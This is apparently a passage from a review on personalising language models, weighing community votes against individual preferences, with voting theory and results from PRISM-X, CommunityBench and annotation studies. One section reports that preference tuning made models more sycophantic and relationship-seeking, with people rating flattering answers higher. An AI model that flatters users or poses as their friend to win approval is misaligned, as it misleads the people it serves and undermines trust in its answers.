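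The guarantee also covers only a group's average. It is strongest when nearly all members share a favourite answer and weaker when they disagree. Perfectly consistent votes can weaken it further, because they show which answer each person prefers but not by how much. If most over-55s want short answers, the method can serve them well on average but still give Ruth a worse answer than she would have got without the label.

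## Whether a community's vote can stand for its members

Serving a group well on average helps Ruth only if the group's preference is a good guide to hers. ComPO depends on an inference of this kind: r/AskHistorians votes for long, sourced answers and Ruth is a member, so a long, sourced answer will probably suit her. The inference needs four premises:

- The people who vote resemble the other members.
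- They vote for answers that they would want for themselves.
- Members largely agree with one another.
- The kind of answer that wins overall also suits the member on the question she is asking.

Vote totals alone can't show whether any of these is true.

### Voters and silent members

Only a small share of Reddit's visitors vote, and a few people do much of the voting. *Consumers and Curators* found that about half of the users it studied voted in under 1% of their interactions. The research review *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) describes a year-long log of everything 309 users did on the site. In that log, 16% of the users accounted for more than half of all interactions. Each person has one vote per comment, but someone who votes in every thread influences a dataset far more than someone who votes twice a year.

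Low turnout matters only if voters and non-voters have different tastes. Suppose 10% of a subreddit's members vote, and 70% of voters prefer long answers but only 45% of the other members do. Long answers win the vote, although 52.5% of all members prefer short ones.

Nobody outside Reddit can check for such a gap, because votes are anonymous. Commenters can't stand in for voters, since many people who never post probably vote, as *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) points out.

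Some evidence suggests that who votes could matter. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how different groups rank AI models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. A subreddit whose voters are much younger than its readers might therefore favour answers that its readers would not. But tiny differences in preference can make models of nearly equal quality swap places, so 2.8 places may represent only a slight difference in taste.

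### Onlookers and askers

A Reddit voter is usually judging a reply to someone else, whereas an assistant's user is the person who asked. Kumar and colleagues argue that Reddit resembles a chat with an assistant because people in both settings rarely explain their preferences. That is true, but voters and users still have different roles. If Ruth asks r/AskHistorians how to explain the New Deal to a ten-year-old, adults reading the thread may upvote a witty essay when she needed three plain sentences.

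People also vote for reasons other than liking the content. When Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, announced a possible change in 2021, one user explained that they had upvoted the post to welcome the consultation, not necessarily to endorse the change.

On Stack Exchange, the asker can accept one answer and other users can vote, which allows a comparison between askers and onlookers. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) studied 250 of the site's communities and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance. This low figure probably exaggerates how much askers and voters disagree. Popular questions attract more votes for all their answers, so the correlation could be well below 1 even if every asker accepted the top-scoring answer.

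When askers and voters disagree, the asker may be the worse judge. Burghardt and colleagues found that askers relied more than voters on shortcuts, such as an answer's position on the page and how much of the page it filled. Users must earn some reputation before they can vote, so voters may also know the subject better. But voters are not independent of the asker, since they were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it.

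In 2021 Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, tested whether later visitors found the answer accepted by the asker or the one scored highest by voters more useful. On questions where the two differed, it showed half of the visitors the accepted answer first and the other half the highest-scoring answer first. Visitors copied text from the first answer 6.9% of the time when it was the accepted one and 11.2% when it was the highest-scoring one. Position can't explain the difference because each answer was measured in first place, but visitors could see the scores and may have been influenced by them.

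Many of these visitors presumably had a problem similar to the asker's, so they were in a similar position to an assistant's new user. The community's favourite seems to have been a better guide for them than one earlier asker's choice. The experiment doesn't show which answer was better for the original asker.

Stack Overflow then stopped putting accepted answers first, and Stack Exchange asked its other communities whether they wanted to do the same. According to its list, 28 did, including Physics, Mathematics and Chemistry. Ten preferred to keep the asker's choice at the top, including Parenting, Interpersonal Skills and The Workplace. This suggests that communities trust onlookers less when a good answer depends on the asker's circumstances. There are exceptions, such as Pets, which switched to votes, and one user estimated that only about 30 people took part on some large sites.

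Even voters who try to judge what the asker needs will find it hard. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared coding answers on behalf of an imaginary user with particular preferences. They found it difficult to tell whether an answer met technical preferences they did not share, and when answers were long, they sometimes skimmed and relied on rules of thumb.

### Disagreement within a community

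Suppose everyone votes for the answer they would want themselves. Two communities of equal size are choosing between answers A and B. In the first, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, and in the second the proportions are reversed. A developer who does not know a user's community can satisfy only 50% of users. A developer who does know it can give A to the first community and B to the second, which satisfies 60%.

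Yet the communities account for very little of the variation in preferences. Score each person 1 for preferring A and 0 for preferring B. The variance of such scores is the share who prefer A multiplied by the share who prefer B. That is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the whole population and $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ inside each community. The remaining 0.01 comes from the difference between the two communities' averages:

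$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{0.24}_{\text{within communities}}+\underbrace{0.01}_{\text{between communities}}$$

Only 4% of the variance therefore lies between communities, and 96% is between members of the same community. The table shows how both figures change as the communities become more united:

| Split in the two communities | Users satisfied if the community is known | Variance between communities |
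|---|---|---|
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 60% | 4% |
| 70/30 and 30/70 | 70% | 16% |
| 80/20 and 20/80 | 80% | 36% |
| 90/10 and 90% for the other answer | 90% | 64% |

The ten-point gain in the first row supports community models, while the 4% counts against them. The gain matters to a company with millions of users, but for one user the community's favourite is still wrong 40% of the time.

The overall gain also leaves some users worse off. If the developer previously gave everyone A, switching the second community to B pleases 30% of all users, who were dissatisfied before, but disappoints another 20%, who were happy with A. Gârbacea argues that personalisation can help people with minority preferences without making others worse off. That may be possible when a model adapts to each person, but adapting to communities can give a community's minority a worse answer than they had before.

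Kumar and colleagues write that in ComPO they "assume homogeneous preferences within each community". They concede that this may overlook differences among members, and they call for methods that can capture those differences.

Dividing a community by demographics would not necessarily help. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that PRISM's participants tended to prefer answers that sounded less human, with no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods for overlooking variation within groups, and has a model generate several perspectives for each demographic group instead of one. Its predicted opinion distributions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real ones than those of an earlier method. However, a developer with a better estimate of how opinions vary still would not know which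 opinion Ruth holds.

### Robinson and the ecological fallacy

A developer might try to infer what Ruth wants from patterns across communities. Suppose subreddits with more graduates give more votes to long answers. If the developer concluded that graduates like long answers, and that Ruth, as a graduate, does too, they would be committing the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from a fact that holds only of groups.

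The classic demonstration is by Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). He used the 1930 American census to calculate how illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth, first across regions and states and then across individual people aged ten and over:

| Correlation with illiteracy | Nine regions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
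| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | +0.118 |

The regional correlation with illiteracy greatly exaggerates the individual relationship for race and has the wrong sign for foreign birth. Robinson's table shows that about 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, yet regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Both facts can be true if immigrants tend to live where the native-born population is unusually literate. Regional percentages give the share of people who are immigrants and the share who are illiterate, but not the share who are both.

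Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, give an example with two polling stations. At one, 20% of eligible voters are men and turnout is 70%. At the other, 60% are men and turnout is 40%. Men vote at a higher rate than women at both stations, with 75% against 69% at the first and 50% against 25% at the second. Someone who saw only the station totals might conclude the opposite, because the station with more men has lower turnout for both sexes.

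Robinson concluded that researchers can't substitute group correlations for individual ones. Gnaldi and colleagues report that few people now reject all inferences from groups to individuals, because the conditions for a valid inference are better understood. In their example, group data would give the right answer if each sex's turnout did not vary systematically with the share of men at a polling station. But they also show that nobody can check this condition from group totals alone. A developer who wants to know whether graduates like long answers therefore needs some data on individual graduates.

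### When the majority's favourite comes second

Even complete data on a community's comparisons can produce a surprising favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training on pooled preferences ranks answers by Borda count, which is based on each answer's average share of votes against the others. Suppose 60% of a community's members prefer a long answer to a medium one and a medium one to a short one, while the other 40% rank the medium answer first, the short one second and the long one last.

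| Answer | Against long | Against medium | Against short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer has the highest average, although 60% of members prefer the long one to both alternatives.

This follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. When the loss is at its minimum, the fitted scores must satisfy

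$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

for every answer $a$. The left side is the total share of votes that the model predicts for $a$ against the others, and the right side is the share it actually wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the answers' scores have to be in the same order as their Borda counts. In the example, the medium answer's score is about 0.31 above the long answer's. The model therefore predicts that the medium answer would beat the long one 58% of the time, when in fact it wins only 40%.

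Without the short answer, the long one wins. An option that is nobody's first choice can therefore change which of the other two the model ranks higher. A community's apparent taste depends partly on which answers people happened to compare.

The medium answer may be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches average satisfaction if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition probably fails when some answers divide a community much more than others, as political answers do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, however many there are.

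Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer the short answer to the medium one, the averages become 60% for long, 50% for short and 40% for medium, so the long answer, their favourite, wins. A Reddit user who downvotes a good answer because it competes with a better one uses a similar tactic.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and Reddit's data do not meet these conditions. ComPRed's pairs record only which comment scored higher. If the scores followed the majority on every pair, the long answer would win both its comparisons and come first, but the data would contain no record of the 40% who like it least.

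### Five voters and three questions

So far the members have chosen between whole answers. A model that learns a community's general tendencies can also combine the preferences of different majorities into one answer that most members dislike. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this kind of paradox in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976).

The following version has the same votes as an example by Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. Five members of a history forum say whether they want three features in an answer:

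| Member | Sources | Historians' disagreements | More than a page | Agreement with the majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each feature wins by three votes to two, so the majority result is an answer with all three. Yet three of the five members disagree with that result on two of the three features, and would prefer an answer with none of them. Average agreement still looks acceptable, at 9 of 15 choices or 60%, because the other two members get everything they want.

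This example treats the three features as equally important. If the first member cares about sources far more than anything else, they may be satisfied after all. Baharav and colleagues show that when voters weigh the questions differently, the combinations that can win majority support may be much further from the question-by-question result.

The paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the votes across all the questions. If more than half the members disagree with the result on more than half the questions, their disagreements alone make up more than a quarter of all votes, so the average majority must be below three-quarters. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox also can't occur if no two voters differ on more than about 41% of the questions. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the first member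 differs from every other member on two questions out of three.

These rules guarantee only that most members will not be outvoted on most features. A forum in which 75% want every feature and 25% want none passes the three-quarters test, but the 25% get nothing they want. Gârbacea makes a similar point about people who are in the minority on formality, detail and communication style all at once. Even when minorities don't overlap like this, fewer members get everything they want as the number of features grows. With ten unrelated features and a 60% majority on each, only 0.6% of people would want the winning version of all ten.

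The majority preference across many questions can also be wrong for a particular one. Ruth usually wants long answers in r/AskHistorians, but if she asks what year the New Deal began, she may want only the date. ComPO receives the question as well as the subreddit's name, so it could learn this distinction, but only if the subreddit's votes include enough examples.

### Where a community's vote is useful

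The strongest argument for using a community's vote is that the developer often knows nothing else about the user. In the 60/40 example, the vote raises the chance of a good answer from 50% to 60% before the user has given any feedback. The premises then need to hold only well enough for the vote to do better than a guess based on all users.

A vote also averages out individual mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between answers three days later and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every choice has the same chance of matching a person's lasting preference, that chance is about 80%, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. In a community whose members all had the same lasting preference, the majority of 11 such votes would match it about 99% of the time.

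A community's vote can therefore be better evidence about Ruth than a single choice of her own. Suppose her community mostly prefers A but she once chose B. Using the 80% figure, Bayes' rule gives the chance that she really prefers B:

| Members who prefer A | After Ruth chooses B once | After she chooses B twice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 91% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% |

In the most united community, Ruth's first choice of B is more likely to be a slip than a real preference. If she chooses B a second time, a real preference becomes the more likely explanation. The community's vote is therefore most useful at the start, and a developer who keeps following it after repeated evidence about Ruth is making a mistake. Averaging votes also removes only random errors. If most voters favour the same answer because they saw it first, more votes will not correct the result.

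On some questions, the community's verdict is the right target even when the user disagrees with it. If Ruth asks whether her draft would be welcome in r/AskHistorians, she needs an answer based on the forum's standards rather than her own taste. Gârbacea, who argues for learning individual preferences, lists shared standards among the credible objections to that view.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, provide some evidence that votes can reveal standards that are hard to write down. They note that people learn a field's norms partly by observing what it rewards. They collected 317 million judgements in seven fields, including software, journalism and fiction, and compared models that used explicit criteria with models trained directly on texts and judgements. The direct models predicted the judgements better in every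 field, and explicit criteria fell furthest short on community votes. A model trained on a forum's votes may therefore learn norms that the forum's written rules leave out.

The analysis divides each judgement into a shared part and a remainder that combines noise with personal preference. Ignoring the remainder makes sense when the aim is to learn a forum's norms, but it discards Ruth's own preferences. If she asks an assistant to draft a comment for r/AskHistorians, it should follow the forum's rules on citing sources and let her decide what the comment argues.

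## What experiments show about group and individual information

A community's vote should help most when the developer knows nothing else about a user, and should add little once a model has learned from that user's own choices. The clearest tests of both predictions come from annotation studies, in which many people label texts and the dataset records who gave each label.

### Real and shuffled groups

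In 2023 Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans, about 22 per person, on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model processed each comment and passed the result to a separate final layer for each annotator, trained only on that person's judgements. They then added a layer for each demographic group, so that, for example, all women shared one layer and all men another.

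Extra layers can improve a model simply by making it larger. To allow for this, the researchers trained another version in which they shuffled people among the groups at random but kept the groups' sizes. If demographics matter, real groups should beat shuffled ones. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal importance, out of 100:

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
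|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

No difference was statistically significant, either for these groups or for groups based on education or sexual orientation. The scores for non-binary people are very uncertain because there were only 23 of them.

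Demographics may still be related to judgements of toxicity. Every version of the model had a layer for each annotator, so the experiment measured what a demographic label adds to information about the individual. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group label can provide a reasonable first guess about a stranger. They also tested only one attribute at a time, and a combination might be more informative.

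### A number in place of a profile

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how individual annotators rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They combined 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education together, an arbitrary number identifying the annotator, or both. The team also tested the models on annotators who were not in the training data.

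When the test covered new texts but annotators from the training data, the demographic profile improved predictions on all five tasks. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding the profile to the number made no substantial difference. When the test covered new annotators, no version predicted noticeably better than the one given only the text, even though the profile, unlike the number, could have provided useful information about people absent from the training data.

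The profile seems to have helped with familiar annotators because it often identified a single person. In the politeness data, Ruth's profile, a Hispanic woman in her fifties with a college degree, matched exactly one annotator. A model given this description can learn one woman's habits without learning anything about Hispanic women or graduates. By contrast, 24 annotators were White women in their sixties with a college degree. Orlikowski and colleagues found large gains for people with unique profiles but no consistent gain for people with common ones.

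These results are evidence against using demographic labels as a first guess at a user's preferences, though the model could have missed a weak pattern. In the intimacy task, for instance, it had data from only 182 people to learn how four attributes affect ratings. The study also doesn't cover communities that people choose to join, which may reveal more about their tastes than age or race does.

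### Demographic profiles in newer models

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether larger or newer models can predict a demographic group's ratings without further training. They used three of the same five tasks and 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. They asked each model to rate a text, either with no information about the annotator or as a member of a named group, and compared its probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings the group's members had given.

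The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if all the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other. Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, which had received no instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests). Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, the match improved for five, stayed the same for two and got worse for five.

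The average change for instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Asking these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their match with Black annotators by 0.033. The drop was 0.074 when the task was to rate offensiveness, which is equivalent to moving 30% of the model's probability one step further from the group's ratings.

This is partly because the models exaggerate differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator, but the corresponding profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments almost exactly as offensive as everyone else did, yet the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile moves a model towards a stereotype of the group.

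### PRISM-X: four models tested blind

Labelling a comment is different from choosing an assistant's answer. PRISM-X is the most direct test of whether people prefer a model that has learned from their own choices. In September 2025 Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

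- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct;
- the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- the same model after personalised DPO, which also learned from each person's identifier;
- a prompted model, which received a description of the person but no extra training.

Personalised DPO, or P-DPO, gives each user $u$ an embedding. The embedding takes the form of ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers that go in front of the prompt where words would normally be. To avoid learning every embedding from scratch, the method builds each one from $K$ shared components:

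$$e_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}V_k.$$

Users share the components $V_k$ and differ only in their weights $w_{u,k}$. This is the same idea as learning a few weights on shared reward features, except that the result goes directly into the language model. Training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together.

The score of an answer now depends on the user:

$$s_\theta(y\mid x,u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

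Write $\Delta_u=s_\theta(y_w\mid x,u)-s_\theta(y_l\mid x,u)$ for the preferred answer's lead over the other one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{P\text{-}DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(\Delta_u)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta_{u_0})\big],$$

where $u_0$ is a generic user who stands for everybody. Every preference pair therefore trains both the personal embedding and the generic one, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A newcomer gets the generic embedding.

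Participants talked to the models about anything they liked, something that mattered to them, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they first chose among four answers to the same opening message. After talking to all four models, they rated each from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription:

| Model | Chosen first | Rating compared with generic model | Weekly price compared with generic model |
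|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Tuning on pooled preferences produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Tuning to the individual added a statistically significant 1.46 points. Its lead in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and its lead in final rankings was far from significant.

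The comparison may understate the value of knowing about a person. The pooled model had also trained on the participants' ratings, so the two tuned models differed only in whether they had data on who gave each rating. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a pooled model can adapt to people through their questions. If religious participants tend to ask about faith, for example, the model can learn what they like without any information about who is asking.

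Prompting did worst. Half the participants got a model prompted only with their demographics, and the other half got one also prompted with a GPT-4o summary of their stated preferences and past conversations. Ratings averaged 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the summary added. The generic model's rating also works out at about 59, so the prompts with summaries made little difference, while those with only demographics lowered ratings. Participants also found it less acceptable in principle to infer preferences from information such as demographics or chat history (53 on a scale from 0 to 100) than to use explicit feedback (74).

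### Longer and more flattering answers

Some of these differences have little to do with personalisation. First answers averaged 355 characters for the tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, and people tended to choose longer answers. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. A rough calculation from these figures shows how much length alone could explain:

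| Model | Odds of being chosen, relative to generic model | Odds predicted from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Personalised prompt | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Length could account for almost all of the prompted model's disadvantage and most of the pooled model's advantage, but only a little over half of the individually tuned model's advantage. The study's own statistical adjustment for length gave a similar result. The individually tuned model kept a significant lead over the generic one on all three main measures, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

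Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. On a scale from 1 to 10, scored by GPT-5.4, sycophancy rose by 0.50, relationship-seeking (such as posing as a friend) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of each quality. With length held constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, and an extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher.

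These trait scores combine the two tuned models, so they don't show whether individual tuning leads to more flattery than pooled tuning. The session also lasted only 52 minutes on average, too short to show how flattery affects people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked for advice every day for five days. Some used a model with no personal information, and others used one that remembered their earlier conversations or had their answers to a survey. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Personalisation did affect people's attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information.

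PRISM-X compared a model tuned to everybody with models tuned to individuals, but it did not test models tuned to groups, such as people in the same country or people with similar ratings. A group model might fall between the two, which would limit its gain to 1.46 points. It might also beat both, because a group of 50 similar people would provide about 950 comparisons, while PRISM has a median of only 19 per person. To test this properly, a researcher would need to add models for real groups and for random groups of the same size, and then ask the same people to compare them blind.

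### Simulated users as judges

Experiments with hundreds of returning participants are expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to play the users. Kirk and colleagues tested this substitution by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, description of their values and instructions for how an AI model should behave.

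In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models. Both versions recovered the broad order, with the two tuned models ahead of the generic one and the prompted one last. However, the version based on real conversations put pooled tuning ahead of individual tuning, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

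Simulated users were much worse at predicting a particular person's favourite:

| Judge | Picked the person's favourite of four models |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row measures how often the model people rated highest was also the one they ranked first. People weren't always consistent, but they agreed with themselves far more often than GPT-4o agreed with them.

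Averages can be accurate even when individual judgements are poor, because errors in different directions cancel out. If people split 60/40 between two options, a judge that guesses at random in the same proportions matches the overall result but is right about only 52% of individuals. A simulated user may therefore help a developer choose one model for everybody, yet be nearly useless for testing whether the model suits a particular person.

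The simulation had other faults. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in last position best 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. GPT-4o also flattered the models more than people did and chose blander topics, such as remote work, whereas people brought up abortion or immigration. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since developed better simulators. But much of the evidence for personalisation methods still comes from older ones, and ComPO's win rates also depend on GPT-4's predictions of what a community would like.

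### What CommunityBench tests

CommunityBench is the largest test of what models know about communities, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. Lin and Wei gave 17 models four tasks:

| Task | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the community's favourite answer | DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% correct |
| Predict how votes divide among the answers | Grok-4 | 34.5% correct about the top answer |
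| Match a pattern of votes to a community | GPT-4o | 84.3% correct |
| Write an answer in the community's style | DeepSeek-R1 | Highest rating from three AI judges |

The best result on the first task is only modestly above the 25% expected from guessing. The benchmark has fewer than two questions per community, so it can show a general weakness on small communities but can't measure how well a model knows r/AskHistorians in particular.

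GPT-4o's 84% accuracy is much higher, but it comes mostly from recognising topics. When Lin and Wei removed the votes, leaving only the question and answers, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy. For example, a reader can guess that a question about primary sources came from a history forum without knowing which answer the forum's members prefer.

DeepSeek-R1 came first at writing in a community's style but identified the top answer in the vote-prediction task only 9.6% of the time, far below chance. Lin and Wei limited every model to 1,024 tokens of output, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, may have reached that limit before it could answer. Its low scores are therefore probably a poor measure of its knowledge of communities.

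Lin and Wei also argue that learning about communities helps a model predict individuals, whom they describe as combinations of several group identities. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their community data, and it predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than a model that had not been fine-tuned but was prompted with a description of the person's demographics.

This comparison can't support the claim, because fine-tuning taught the model about communities and also trained it to choose among opinions. The training in choosing might have improved its survey predictions by itself, even if every training question had carried the wrong community's profile. Training a second model on shuffled profiles would separate the two effects, as shuffled groups did in the toxicity study. The surveys also described people by attributes such as religion and social status, so the experiment doesn't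 show whether knowing someone's subreddits would help.

They also found that a model given all of a person's attributes predicted the survey answers better than one given any single attribute. Its answers matched those of each single-attribute model less than half the time. Predictions based only on Ruth being a graduate would therefore often differ from predictions that also used her age, religion and income.

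### Pooling people who may have little in common

Zhang, Adila and colleagues (2025), in *Personalize Your LLM*, found that combining users worked better than adapting to one user at a time. Their method, Chameleon, leaves the model's weights alone and changes its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a small part of a user's history and writes two descriptions, one of the user's preferences and one of a neutral style.
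2. It answers questions under each description, which produces artificial preference pairs.
3. An algorithm finds a direction $p$ in the activations that is typical of the personal answers and a direction $n$ that separates out the neutral ones.
4. When the model answers a new question, the method strengthens $p$ and removes $n$.

For an activation $a$, the last step is

$$a'=a+\frac{\langle a,p\rangle}{\langle p,p\rangle}\,p,\qquad a''=a'-\frac{\langle a',n\rangle}{\langle n,n\rangle}\,n.$$

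The first equation doubles the part of $a$ that lies along $p$, and the second removes the part of the result that lies along $n$. To adapt to a group, Chameleon combines the artificial pairs of all the group's members and finds one $p$ and one $n$ for the whole group.

On two tasks, tagging films and predicting product ratings, results improved as the group grew from one user to 100. But the researchers chose the users at random, so the group had no particular taste in common. Larger groups probably gave a better estimate of something most users share, such as how people generally choose tags.

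Results for newcomers support this reading. With Mistral 7B, Chameleon raised accuracy on film tags from 19.8% to 39.6% for users in the group and to 36.3% for newcomers outside it. Newcomers therefore gained 83% as much as group members, although the method had learned nothing from their histories. These results are good evidence for pooling data when each person has little of it, but not for dividing people into groups.

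*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the middle level. It compares one shared reward model with sets of three, four or five cluster models, where each user joins the cluster whose model best predicts their choices. Each user then fine-tunes a personal copy of the shared or cluster model. The single shared model was the better starting point. A cluster's model may fit its members more closely, but it learns from fewer people, and the loss of data seems to have mattered more here.

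*Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that use group attributes, individual traits or both. The individual model read a person's earlier posts and kept a running summary of them. The combined model did the same but also learned to predict the writer's age or personality. The combined model worked best for estimating someone's age or openness to experience from many posts. For classifying a single text, such as judging whether a tweet supported or opposed something, individual context alone worked best.

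These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because age is itself a group attribute, and a model that has learned about such attributes has an advantage in estimating it. A person's stance on an issue is closer to a preference, and group information made the estimates of stance worse. However, the models were small, and the group-only model's results are hard to compare with the others' because it had a different architecture.

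### Reasons for the conflicting results

The results conflict most on whether information about individuals helps. *Beyond Demographics* found that an identifying number for each person greatly improved predictions of their ratings, but individual tuning added very little in PRISM-X. Eldagla and colleagues also found that personal weights did not improve predictions on PRISM or Community Alignment.

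The amount of data per person doesn't explain this well. In four of the five tasks in *Beyond Demographics*, annotators gave only 40 to 50 labels each on average. Personal weights still didn't help when Eldagla and colleagues looked separately at the 141 people in their Community Alignment sample with at least 200 preference pairs and the 37 with at least 250. They also removed the penalty that keeps personal weights small, in case it was hiding an effect, and got the same result.

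A better explanation may be the difference between ratings and comparisons. People use rating scales differently, and some call nearly everything offensive. Suppose person $u$ rates a text $y$ as $q(y)+b_u$, where $q(y)$ is a quality that everyone perceives alike and $b_u$ is how generous that person is. Learning $b_u$ improves predictions of the person's ratings. But when the same person compares two texts,

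$$\big(q(A)+b_u\big)-\big(q(B)+b_u\big)=q(A)-q(B),$$

and the personal part cancels. An identifying number could therefore be very useful for predicting ratings and useless for predicting preferences. One could test this by turning the annotators' ratings into preference pairs and checking whether the number still helps.

Even for preference pairs, the evidence on individuals is mixed. Movva and colleagues reported that personal weights on subjective features improved predictions for Community Alignment's annotators. Their features were recognisable qualities such as informality, whereas Eldagla and colleagues learned directions in a reward model's internal representation. Personal tastes may be easier to detect when a model uses a few specific qualities.

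Findings about real and shuffled groups also conflict. Shuffling made no difference to predictions of toxicity, but in Wang and colleagues' film experiment, random clusters eliminated the benefit of Personalized GRPO. The two studies used clusters differently. In the toxicity study, they were meant to help predict what a person would say, which each person's own layer may already have done. In the film study, they determined whose past rewards the algorithm used as a standard of comparison during training. Clusters can be useful for that purpose if some groups' choices are harder to predict than others', even if knowing a person's cluster does little to help predict which film they would like.

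Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models matched annotators' ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.85 between the logarithm of model size and the score. But across all 23 models they tested, size had almost no correlation (0.016) with the benefit from a demographic profile. On CommunityBench, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 picked a community's favourite answer 36.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

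Model size could matter more for information about individuals. Nearly all the models trained in these experiments had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the prompted models in PRISM-X had 8 or 70 billion and dated from 2024. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with frontier models. A stronger model might make good use of a summary of Ruth's past choices, including that she wants sources in one forum and a short argument in another.
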